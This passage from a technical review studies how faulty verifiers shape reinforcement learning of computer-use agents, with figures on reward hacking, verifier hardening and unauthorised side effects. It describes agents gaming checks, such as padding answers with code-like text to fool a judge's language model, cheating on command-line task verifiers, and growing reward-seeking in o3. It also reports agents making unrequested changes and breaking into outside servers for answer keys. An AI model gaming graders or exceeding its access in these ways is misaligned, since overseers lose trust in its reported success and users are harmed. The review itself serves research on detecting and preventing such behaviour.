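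A single wrong advantage has little effect unless later groups repeat it. If the checker passes one of eight failed rollouts at random, each rollout has a one-in-eight chance of getting +2.65 and otherwise gets −0.38. The average is zero, so no behaviour benefits in the long run. If one rollout uses a trick that always passes and the other seven fail, the trick gets +2.65 every time. When four of the eight use it, its advantage is +1.00. When all eight use it, every advantage is zero, so the agent gains nothing by going back to doing the task properly. A real skill would get the same advantages as it spread.

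### Random errors and repeatable ones

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in verifiable rewards. It calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it.

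Random errors weaken the signal without changing its direction, as long as there aren't too many. If a verifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, a success earns 0.8 on average and a failure earns 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. In general it is:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information. When it is negative, training pushes the model towards failure.

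Models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards, though the amount varies by model. One experiment in the review flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions while training Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics. The model reached 72.0% on a standard test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when 30% of the rewards were wrong. Flipping 10% of individual rewards did more damage than flipping up to 15% of whole groups. One likely reason is that when every attempt in a group fails and the verifier passes them all, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage is zero.

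Repeatable false positives can be far more destructive. Egashira and colleagues, whose work Gupta and Joshi draw on, trained a model on arithmetic with a verifier that passed any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. The damage depended on how much extra reward the word earned and how often the model already used it. A word that triggered the error only half the time didn't cause this problem, because correct answers earned more reward.

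This suggests that hard tasks are more exposed to reward hacking. A trick that earns the reward half the time would raise the average reward of an agent that succeeds on 5% of its attempts, but lower that of an agent that succeeds on 85%.

Some systematic errors cause little harm because the model never learns to trigger them. In one experiment, weak tests for computer programs raised the training reward by about eight points but hardly changed accuracy on held-out problems. Models can also learn to avoid a systematic false negative. When a checker rejected answers in English, a model learned to answer in Chinese.

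Errors in GUI signals are mostly systematic. A state check repeats its mistake whenever the same state recurs, and ZeroGUI's judge usually gave the same verdict when run again. The results on random flips are therefore a poor guide to how much error a GUI agent can tolerate. A loose condition, such as CUA-Gym's acceptance of an empty file with the right name, is the more dangerous kind of error if the agent comes across it.

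Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Gupta and Joshi write that training studies of agentic verification do not yet exist. That is slightly too strong, since ZeroGUI compared the final scores of agents trained with judges of different precision. But final scores can't show whether an agent learned to trigger a particular error by the judge.

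### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know how often a judge errs, they can adjust the reward. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, use this formula:

corrected reward = (observed reward − false-positive rate) / (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

For the verifier that accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, the denominator is 0.7, so a pass becomes 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29 and a fail becomes −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. A real success passes 80% of the time, so its average corrected reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. A real failure averages 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The method corrects the average rewards but doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong.

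Sumyk and Kosovan's judge, the open model Qwen2-VL-7B, saw only the request and the final screenshot. They measured its error rates separately for macOS, Windows and Linux on tasks reserved for that purpose. They then trained the UI-TARS agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a method older than GRPO that uses a second learned model to estimate the expected reward. They tried both a single agent for all three systems and a separate agent for each:

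| Training | macOSWorld | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 33.1% | 28.3% |
| One agent, raw verdicts | 12.9% | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| One agent, corrected rewards | 14.4% | 40.3% | 39.9% |
| Separate agents, raw verdicts | 14.9% | 35.7% | 41.8% |
| Separate agents, corrected rewards | 20.3% | 44.2% | 43.2% |

The correction raised the separate agents' scores by an average of 5.1 percentage points and the single agent's by 1.6. It's unclear why it helped the separate agents more. Within each of their training runs, the formula changed all passes to one number and all fails to another. PPO's estimate of the expected reward can offset the shift, which leaves mainly larger updates, much like a higher learning rate. Sumyk and Kosovan note that such changes make no difference to this kind of training in expectation, although they can affect it in practice. Each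 setup has only one published score, so variation between runs may also explain part of the gain.

Under GRPO the correction has no effect at all if the error rates are the same for every rollout in the group. Write FP for the false-positive rate and J for the denominator. The correction subtracts FP from every reward, which also lowers the mean by FP. It then divides both the differences from the mean and the standard deviation by J:

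[(rᵢ − FP) / J − (mean − FP) / J] / (standard deviation / J) = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

In a group where two of eight rollouts pass, the corrected rewards are 1.29 and −0.14, with a mean of 0.21 and a standard deviation of 0.62. Normalising them gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58, the same as without the correction. Gupta and Joshi explain that methods designed for GRPO therefore apply a correction after normalisation.

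The formula can change the advantages if error rates differ within the group. Suppose a judge accepts 30% of failed rollouts that end with a confident message but only 5% of other failures, and rejects 10% of successes with or without such a message. The corrected reward would be 1.17 for a pass and −0.50 for a fail if the rollout ends confidently, and 1.12 and −0.06 otherwise. Both kinds of failure would then average zero, so a confident message would no longer raise a failed rollout's average reward. But the developer has to know that confident messages mislead the judge, and it may then be simpler to hide the message from the judge. If a trick always works, its false-positive rate is 100% and the denominator is zero or negative, so no correction is possible.

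Error rates can also drift as the agent changes. If the false-positive rate in the first example rose from 10% to 30% and the developer kept using 10%, a failed rollout would earn an average of (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 0.29 instead of zero. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

### How an agent exploited Gaia2's verifier

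In a case from Meta, training exposed a weakness in a carefully built verifier. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of tasks in simulated phone apps, which agents operate by calling software tools instead of using a screen. The verifier compares every action that changes something with a recorded correct action. It requires an exact match for values such as an email's identifier, and uses a language model to compare flexible text such as the email's content. It ignores actions that only read information, so the agent can look things up in any way.

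On 450 runs labelled by hand, this verifier was far more accurate than a language model judging alone. But when Froger and colleagues used an initial version as the reward for reinforcement learning, the agent learned to exploit it by filling its answers with increasingly complex code-like text, which led the verifier's language model to accept wrong answers. A sample of ordinary runs would probably not reveal this problem, because agents are unlikely to write such answers until training rewards them.

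The exploit appeared in search tasks, where only the final message to the user counts. The exact checks had almost nothing to test in these tasks, so the reward depended on the language model's judgment. In a task that also required the right calendar entry, misleading the language model would not have been enough to earn the reward.

Froger and colleagues added a check on the answer's style and report that this stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. A language model also runs this check, so it could have weaknesses. Other systems that combine exact checks with a model, such as WebArena's scoring of written answers and CUA-Gym's image tasks, may have similar weaknesses.

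### When the verifier is too lenient

Researchers usually struggle to measure how far an agent's reward has drifted from its real performance, because they have no perfect score to compare it with. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task that has one. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. A language model has to explain each decision by naming the features that caused it. The features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features caused each decision.

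They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with different faulty verifiers while the exact one scored every answer in parallel. The model's true score was 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two scores, they come from two runs:

| Verifier used as the reward | True score after training |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Checks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667 and 0.639 |
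| Checks only that the relevant features are included | 0.692 |
| Checks only the decision, ignoring the explanation | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875 and 0.840 |

One verifier checked only that the model named enough features, and another checked only that it named the relevant ones. Neither penalised irrelevant features, so the model learned to name almost everything. The first verifier gave a final score of 0.940, while the true score had fallen to 0.667. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing.

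The verifier with outdated rules was often too strict, but training with it worked about as well as training with the exact verifier. It still usually ranked better answers above worse ones, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on the ranking within a group. Random misreadings, however, harmed training significantly. When each feature had a 15% chance of being misread, about 80% of answers contained at least one misreading.

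Arunkumar and colleagues propose testing a verifier before training by giving it pairs of answers and measuring how often it prefers the worse one. At the same rate of these mistakes, lenient verifiers did about 2.3 times as much damage as strict ones. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. The amount of damage varied even more. The verifier that checked for enough features caused a loss of 0.218 in the first implementation and between 0.017 and 0.096 in the second, where the loss was statistically clear in 7 of 10 runs. So the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Arunkumar and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Mitsuhashi and colleagues, who found random false negatives more damaging than random false positives in grade-school mathematics.

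State checks can have the same fault. *Veritas* audited a check that didn't penalise wrong genes in a list, so an agent could raise its chance of passing by listing more genes. The proposed test would suit such checks. A developer could save several end states of known quality, including nearly correct ones, and see whether the check ranks them correctly. CUA-Gym's conditions cover only two states, so a check could meet them and still reward an agent for padding its answer.

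### Repairing verifiers before training

Developers can also search for exploits directly. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, automated this search for tasks in which agents write code or work through a command line. Their system first moves the verifier to a separate environment and copies over only the files it needs to score, so the agent can't alter the verifier. Two models then take turns. One searches the verifier's code for ways to pass without doing the task, and the other repairs each fault the first one finds.

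A repair must also still accept honest solutions, because it can block cheating by rejecting legitimate work too. The system checks the repair for changes to the task, reruns known correct solutions, and has a model solve the task from scratch. In one comparison using a simpler repair method, honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 passed 93.8% of the time with these checks and 83.0% without them.

For 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a suite of command-line tasks, a weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, made the repairs. Stronger models then tried to cheat. The figures are success rates per attempt, before and after the repairs:

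| Model | Cheating without the verifier's code | Cheating with the verifier's code | Honest attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Weaker models can therefore remove many faults that stronger ones would exploit, with little effect on honest work. But even without the verifier's code, Claude Opus 5 cheated on about one task in six when given three attempts, and reinforcement learning makes many more attempts than that. Zeng and colleagues told the models to cheat, so their results don't measure how often an agent would discover the same faults during training.

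The method should carry over most easily to GUI tasks that end in a saved file, because a system can copy the file to a separate machine. It is harder to apply to checks that query a running application. OpenComputer's verifiers, for example, run on the same virtual desktop that the agent controls.

Developers can also accept that some faults will remain and limit what the model learns from them. A second signal, such as a model judge, can flag rollouts that seem to have cheated. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026) found that neither penalising these rollouts nor removing them from training works when the second signal makes systematic errors, because the model learns the forms of cheating that the signal misses. Cloud's method lets flagged rollouts update only a separate set of added parameters, which the developer deletes after training. This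 reduced or stopped the cheating while keeping improvements on the intended tasks. The models trained this way by reinforcement learning had at most 8 billion parameters.

Using a trusted verifier for some training steps also helps, but it may have to be used often. In experiments that Gupta and Joshi review, using one at every tenth step made a permanent plateau temporary. Preventing a complete collapse required one at every second step, which would be impractical if a person had to check the rollouts by hand.

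### Whether training teaches the agent to pursue the reward

An agent trained on checked outcomes may learn to aim at whatever the check rewards, even if the check is accurate. This is a deeper objection to all these repairs, which assume that a better verifier produces a better agent. Suppose one agent tries to change the customer's delivery address and another tries to produce the record that the check will accept. With an accurate check, both save the right address and earn the same reward, so training does not favour the first. They may behave differently later, when nobody is checking or when they believe that the check covers only part of the request.

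*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Reward hacking doesn't require reward-seeking, because an agent can stumble on a trick and repeat it without any idea of a grader. The grader can be a program, a learned model or a monitor, so this concern applies to model judges as much as to state checks.

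To measure reward-seeking, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI further trained two copies of a model on invented documents that were meant to change its beliefs. In one test, the first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The second copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. The difference between their choices measures how much the model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about the grader. The researchers used training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognised the test.

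They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Across 14 coding tests, the models also increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of users or developers during the run, although the strength of the trend varied between tests. In a separate experiment, the open model gpt-oss-120b moved towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that had learned to cheat on tests moved by 86 points. A model that learns to exploit faulty checks may therefore become more responsive to graders in general, as well as learning particular tricks.

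This is strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during one large training run. The o3 versions had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the model OpenAI released. They also come from coding and honesty tests, none of which involved a graphical interface. The effect may not be general either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect.

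One explanation for such differences is how varied the training is. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every application, whereas a habit that helps in only one application earns reward only there. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore this idea and hypothesises that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements can be used to test arguments like this one.

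The hypothesis about variety matters for GUI agents because developers want to train them in varied environments. CUA-Gym has 110 environments, partly so that agents learn skills that carry over to unfamiliar software. The same variety could favour an agent that has learned to guess what checks usually test. But a toy model can't show that this happens in GUI training. There, the agent normally can't see the checking program, and it may find learning the software easier than predicting what the check tests.

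Højmark and colleagues' method could test this directly. Researchers could take versions of a GUI agent from before and after reinforcement learning and make two copies of each. They would teach one copy that the grader checks only the saved record, and the other that it also checks for unwanted changes. They could then measure how much the two copies differ in how carefully they treat the rest of the user's data. If that difference is larger after reinforcement learning, the training has made the agent's care depend more on what it expects the grader to check.

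## What a correct final state leaves out

Even if the check on the delivery address never makes a mistake and no agent can exploit it, a pass shows only that the order has the right address. The agent may still have changed other parts of the account or broken the shop's rules along the way. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) describes an instruction as an "imperfect proxy" for what the user intends, even when the task is harmless. In one OSWorld task, for example, the user wants a restricted account for remote logins, and a small configuration mistake could compromise the security of the whole machine.

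### Changes the user did not ask for

If an agent saves the right address but also leaves a box ticked that starts a paid subscription, a check that reads only the order will still pass the rollout. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) acknowledges that its checks have this weakness, since they test whether the requested state exists but not whether anything else changed. *Δτ-Bench* (2026) has the same gap because its definition of success requires only that the agent's changes include all the necessary ones.

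*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measured how often agents make changes that the user has not authorised. Eleven models attempted 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, using software tools instead of a screen. They reached the goal in 89.2% of runs, and 12.8% of those successful runs also included an unauthorised change.

The 12.8% figure overstates the rate for clear requests, which was 4.1% across 156 tasks. The other 45 tasks have deliberately ambiguous requests, such as forwarding Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there are two. In these tasks, the agent should ask for clarification, so any change counts as unauthorised, while the goal counts as met whatever the agent does.

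Models with similar success rates can differ widely in how often they make unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 reached the goal in 87.6% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 88.1%, so a check of the goal alone would rate them almost equally. But DeepSeek V3.2 made unauthorised changes in 23.9% of runs, compared with 7.5% for GPT-5.4.

The rate of unauthorised changes also depends on the software. Models made them in 9.4% of runs when the record to be edited was largely isolated, and in 22.1% when it belonged to a series, a thread or a hierarchy. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* audited the state-changing requests in about 5,800 runs and found few that the task had not called for. Each of its tasks involves a single platform, where one unwanted change affects one record, and the paper predicts that side effects will matter more in harder settings.

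### Listing the permitted changes

The best reply to this objection is to compare the whole state diff with a list of permitted changes. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on replicas of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar, with a diff that covers every database table. The task's author writes assertions, each specifying a type of change (addition, deletion or update), a table, the required field values and the expected number of records. An agent fails the task if it makes any change that doesn't match an assertion, unless the change affects only fields the author has marked as ignorable.

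For the address task, the author would list two entries: a required change to one order's address, to "12 Mill Lane", and an ignored change to that order's time of last edit. The new subscription matches neither entry, so the rollout fails even if the author never foresaw a subscription. The author does have to foresee everything the shop does by itself, such as sending a confirmation email or recalculating the delivery charge. If the list omits one of these, every correct rollout fails, and running a known solution would expose the mistake. An omission that affects only some correct routes is harder to find.

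The customer-service suite *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter comparison, which requires the final database to be identical to a single correct outcome and the agent's replies to contain any information the user needed. To make this fair, Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one outcome was possible, for example by specifying the customer's preferred payment method. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and reviewed those with low success rates for ambiguities. AppWorld, a 2024 suite of simulated apps, tests the final state and also checks for unexpected changes. Among graphical environments, *OpenApps* (2025) gives its reward program the complete state of every app, although its 15 tasks are simple.

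Some suites instead name particular changes that the agent must not make. In *AutomationBench*, Shepard and Salimans (2026) use such prohibitions to stop an agent from emailing everyone in a company to make sure the right person gets the message. They ran trial reinforcement learning on their tasks, found several common tricks and strengthened the checks against them. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses broader prohibitions. In a refund task, for instance, the agent must not modify any unrelated customer or item.

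These designs treat two extra changes differently. In the second column the agent starts the subscription, and in the third it also saves the new address in the customer's address book, which many customers would accept:

| What the author lists | Subscription started | Address book updated |
|---|---|---|
| Required changes only | pass | pass |
| Required changes and some forbidden ones | fail if forbidden | fail if forbidden |
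| The complete correct database | fail | fail |
| Required changes, with all others forbidden | fail | fail |
| Required changes and optional ones, with all others forbidden | fail | pass if listed as optional |

The last design is the most accurate but takes the most work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* uses a version of it, with one list for the goal and another for the authorised changes:

unauthorised changes = changes made − (authorised changes + routine bookkeeping)

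The author must decide which record the agent may edit, which fields it may change, whether it may notify anyone, and whether the request covers linked records in other applications. People don't always agree on these decisions. Three annotators from outside the study reviewed a sample of changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the program on 72, but they reached no majority on some others.

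A state diff also misses changes that the agent makes and then reverses. If the agent starts the subscription and then cancels it, the subscription table may look the same at the end as it did at the start, although the customer may have paid for a month. Checking a log of every change would catch this.

In training, the list determines whether careless rollouts are reinforced. Suppose four of eight rollouts change only the address, two also start the subscription, and two fail to change the address. If the check reads only the order, six rollouts pass, and the two that start the subscription get the same advantage as the clean ones, +0.58. If the check also reads the state diff, the clean rollouts get +1.00 and the other four get −1.00. Partial credit can weaken this correction. In CUA-Gym's shop task, leaving the other products unchanged is worth 0.10, so an agent that damages them can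 still earn 0.90.

### Rules about the route

An agent can break a rule and still reach the correct final state. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent in tau-bench can process a return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which the shop's policy forbids, and still earn the full reward, because the database is the same either way. Reading private data may leave no trace in the database, so even a complete state diff would not show that an agent had opened a confidential financial report while looking for an address.

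Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, attached 3,057 rules to 375 web tasks. The rules cover matters such as asking before a deletion, staying out of restricted pages and not inventing missing details. An agent gets credit only if it completes the task and breaks no rule:

| Agent | Completed | Completed without breaking a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Workflow Memory | 34% | 20% |
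| WorkArena-Legacy | 26% | 15% |
| WebVoyager's agent | 12.8% | 10.3% |
| Average | 24.3% | 15.0% |

On average, about 38% of the completed tasks involved a violation. The WebVoyager agent had the smallest gap, but Levy and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely getting far enough for the rules to apply. Agents completed 18.2% of tasks without a violation when one rule applied, but only 7.1% when five or more did, although their overall completion rate hardly changed.

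These agents all used GPT-4o, so the scores are out of date. The 2026 results from *Task Success Is Not Enough* suggest that newer models still have trouble with consent. They were instructed to ask when a request was ambiguous, but acted without asking in 38.8% of the ambiguous tasks. The two tests are too different to show how much agents have improved.

A program can check many rules about how an agent reaches the final state if it has a log of the agent's actions. In ST-WebAgentBench, programs check for forbidden page addresses, private details typed into forms, and a message to the user before a critical action. The consent check compares the agent's message with a template by text similarity, so it may reject a clear question that is worded differently. The simulated user also approves every request, so the test can't show whether the agent would respect a refusal.

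*AGIBenchmark* (2026) gives separate scores of 0 or 1 for the goal (G), the permitted route (P) and the evidence for the result (E), and multiplies them. If a coding agent repairs and tests a program but earlier tried to write to a protected file, G and E are 1 but P is 0, so the product is 0. Developers can see from the separate scores why a rollout that seemed successful received 0.

Strong agents have taken serious shortcuts to pass outcome checks. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI in which agents broke into other organisations' servers to obtain answer keys.

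The best evidence that constraining how an agent reaches the final state can help in training comes from coding agents. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team studied rewards from tests that examine only the final code. About 4% of one model's rollouts retrieved an existing solution instead of working out the repair. These rollouts passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all rollouts, so the shortcut was more likely to be rewarded. The team then added a monitor to detect such behaviour and a model judge to filter out badly specified tasks. Across three test suites, the share of tasks that the agent passed by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The results don't separate the monitor's effect from the filter's, and graphical software may offer different shortcuts.

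### Results that a program cannot settle

A file's contents can also differ from what a reader sees. In the Draw.io example, if the arrow is a loose line that ends at the edges of both boxes, a reader sees a connection that the file may not record. The file may also record a connection that a reader can't follow because the arrow runs behind a third box. Wei and colleagues marked criteria like this in 17 OpenComputer tasks for a vision model to judge, and kept those tasks for analysis outside the main test. A vision model could score such criteria in training too, as with the chart labels, but its errors would then enter the reward.

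Seventeen is small compared with the 1,000 tasks that Wei and colleagues kept, but it doesn't show how much real work is hard to check, because they gave priority to features that a program could check reliably when they looked for gaps in their coverage of each application. AutomationBench admits a task only if it changes some record and a program can decide whether the result is correct.

Shepard and Salimans make some tasks that call for judgment checkable by requiring the agent to record its decision. For example, an agent assessing a sales lead might enter a score in a field, and the program then compares that score with the expected value. This works if a written policy determines the score, but if experts could reasonably disagree, the check rewards agreement with the task's author.

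Selecting only checkable tasks can make training look more successful than it is. Suppose 80% of what users want is checkable, and training raises success on those tasks by 20 percentage points but lowers it on the rest by 10, because the agent learns to get the stored values right and neglects the layout. The overall gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points, but a test made only of checkable tasks would show a gain of 20. Training could also raise success on the other tasks, since opening menus and saving files are useful for both kinds. Developers can find out only by having people or a model judge score the excluded tasks too.

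The same selection can remove ambiguous requests. Each task in tau-bench has one correct outcome by design, and an agent in AutomationBench gets a single instruction and can't ask the user anything. Training on such tasks gives an agent little practice at noticing when a request has two possible meanings. An ambiguous request can still be checked if the correct result is to change nothing and ask. But an agent that always asks would pass such a check, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* also measures how often agents ask unnecessarily.

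### Finding where a rollout went wrong

Checking only the final state also gives developers little help in improving an agent. Task success is a single bit, as *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve* (2026) notes, and it doesn't show where the run failed. If the task is to produce a report, an agent that fails at the first step and one that fails at the ninth may both produce no report and score 0.

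OSWorld-Pro, which NVIDIA published in September 2026, divides 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals. Each task has about nine, and the agent must complete the earlier ones before the later ones. People labelled every step of a set of recorded rollouts, noting which subgoal it targeted, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step made progress or completed it. Wang and colleagues used these labels to choose a model judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, which then scored the agents:

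| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done | Feasible subgoals done | Clicks that made progress | Keyboard actions that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 85.6% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 74.8% | 93.1% | 86.9% | 73.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 52.5% | 39.0% | 78.2% |

Claude Opus 5 scores 83.4% on OSWorld-Verified and lower on OSWorld-Pro, but the gap doesn't measure what outcome checks miss. OSWorld-Pro uses different tasks, which usually involve more applications, and scores them with a model judge instead of state checks.

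The breakdown is more useful than the overall score. MiniMax M3 has much more trouble with clicks than with the keyboard, so it might benefit from practice at locating elements. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol finish almost the same share of tasks but fail differently. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Claude Opus 5 would have missed about 59% of the subgoals in its unfinished tasks, and GPT-5.6-Sol about 27%. The step labels also show wasted steps that a final check misses. In one rollout, Claude Opus 5 spent 59 consecutive steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

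The judge's verdicts on whether the agent had completed a subgoal matched the human labels 94.1% of the time, close to the 95.6% for an independent human reviewer. The judge was much less reliable at deciding whether a subgoal was feasible or whether a step had made progress, so a developer could trust its count of completed subgoals more than any reward it gave for each step. Scoring the 305 rollouts cost about $250, or 82 cents each, which is about 60 times the cost per verdict in OpenWebRL. Wang and colleagues leave training with these scores to future work.

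Developers can get some of this information from programs. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), whose tasks take agents more than 250 steps on average, replaced the original suite's pass-or-fail scoring with partial rewards. These show how far an agent got, but not why it stopped. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* used the record of each rollout to find the earliest mistake that made it fail. Among 122 real failures, poor planning and failure to check the result of an action were more common than errors in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong place.

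This is the weakest of the four objections to using a final check as the reward. GRPO needs a reward that distinguishes better rollouts from worse ones, and developers can diagnose a sample of failures without putting the diagnosis into the reward. The objection matters more on very long tasks that an agent may never complete.

### Adding constraints or replacing the check

One response to these limits is to keep the outcome check as the main reward and add constraints on side effects and the route the agent takes. The opposing view is that a check with so many omissions shouldn't be the main reward. The best argument for this view, from the Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon*, is that people often can't state everything they want until they see a result that lacks it, so any list of requirements is incomplete. Training widens the gap between the list and what people want, because the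 agent learns to exploit what the list omits. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as agents improve.

But this argument applies to every source of reward. A model judge also has to infer the user's wishes from the request, and even the detailed rubrics of Rosset and colleagues needed a separate pass for side effects. The Qwen Team itself kept executable tests for coding tasks, added monitoring, and planned to revise the whole system as the agent improves. The incompleteness of an outcome check is therefore a reason to add other checks, but not to prefer a judge when the result is a stored record.

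The developer must also decide how heavily to penalise violations of constraints. In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, telling three models to confirm before acting reduced unauthorised changes by 52–71%, but they reached the goal 13–17 percentage points less often. Suppose an agent makes unauthorised changes in 20% of its rollouts, and confirming first reduces this to 8% but lowers its success rate by 15 points. If a success earns 1 and a violation subtracts λ, confirming raises the average reward only when 0.12λ is greater than 0.15, so λ must be above 1.25. Giving zero to every rollout with a violation would be too weak a penalty, because it removes at most the 1 the agent would have earned. To favour confirming in this example, the developer has to treat an unauthorised change as worse than a failed task.

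The case for replacing the outcome check is strongest when the stored state captures little of what the user wants, as when the user asks for a clear diagram or a persuasive letter. For these tasks, a judge that examines the finished work should supply most of the reward, and a program can enforce constraints, for example that the file opens, the figures are correct and nothing else has changed.

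## Do checked rewards train better agents, and does the gain reach real software?

A state check needs software that a program can read and reset, so agents that learn from these checks train largely in replica environments. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) lists more than a dozen projects that generate training environments automatically, and notes that this approach works only where code can specify the environment.

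An agent could score higher after this training because the reward was accurate, because the agent got more practice, or because it first imitated demonstrations. It may also have learned habits that work only in the replica. There is fairly good evidence that skills carry over from replicas to other software, but much less evidence that training with state checks produces better agents than training with a good model judge.

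### Phone apps rebuilt as small websites

*GUI-GENESIS* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) uses mini-apps, small programs that run inside the Chinese messaging app WeChat. An agent first attempts a task in the real mini-app. A coding model then uses the screenshots and actions to build a replica, a small web application for that one task. Even a failed attempt is enough, because it shows what the app looks like and how its pages connect. The coding model also writes a reward function that reads the replica's stored state, and a test script that tries to complete the task.

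About 17% of the replicas never passed this test in five tries. Cao and colleagues trained on them anyway, so that every agent practised the same tasks. The rewards can also give credit for work the agent hasn't done. For "order a beef burger without onions", their example function gives 0.5 if the cart contains a burger and another 0.5 if it contains no onions. As written, it would give 0.5 to an agent that left the cart empty.

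The researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 969 tasks. People then scored it on 149 different tasks in the real mini-apps:

| Where the agent trained | Reward | Real tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | none | 55 | 36.9% |
| Real mini-apps | Model judge | 61 | 40.9% |
| Replicas | Model judge | 62 | 41.6% |
| Replicas | State check | 63 | 42.3% |

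The paper reports relative gains of 14.54% over the starting agent and 3.27% over the agent trained on the real apps. These equal 5.4 and 1.3 percentage points, or eight tasks and two tasks. Switching from the real apps to replicas, with a judge in both cases, added one task, and replacing the judge with the state check added another.

Neither one-task difference means much, because a score near 40% on 149 tasks has a standard error of about four points, or six tasks. The last comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the reward's source, because only the state check gave partial credit.

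The experiment is better evidence that replicas can stand in for real apps at a much lower cost. An action took 0.42 seconds on a replica and 4.81 seconds on a real app, and a rollout took about 6 minutes instead of 14. Cao and colleagues estimate that replicas save over $28,000 for every 12,000 rollouts. Only $60 of that comes from not paying a judge half a cent per verdict, and nearly all the rest comes from not renting phones. Replicas would therefore save almost as much even if a judge scored the rollouts.

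Only part of the improvement carried over to the real apps. The agent trained with state checks gained 5.4 points there, compared with 10.1 points on replicas of the 149 test tasks, as scored by the replicas' own checks.

Cao and colleagues also compared the two rewards on 2,000 end states, half of which the judge had passed and half failed. Over 75% of the passed states scored more than 0.8 on the state check, and 75% of the failed ones scored 0.6 or less. The two signals broadly agree, but we can't tell which is more accurate because nobody labelled the end states independently.

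### Replicas that don't work

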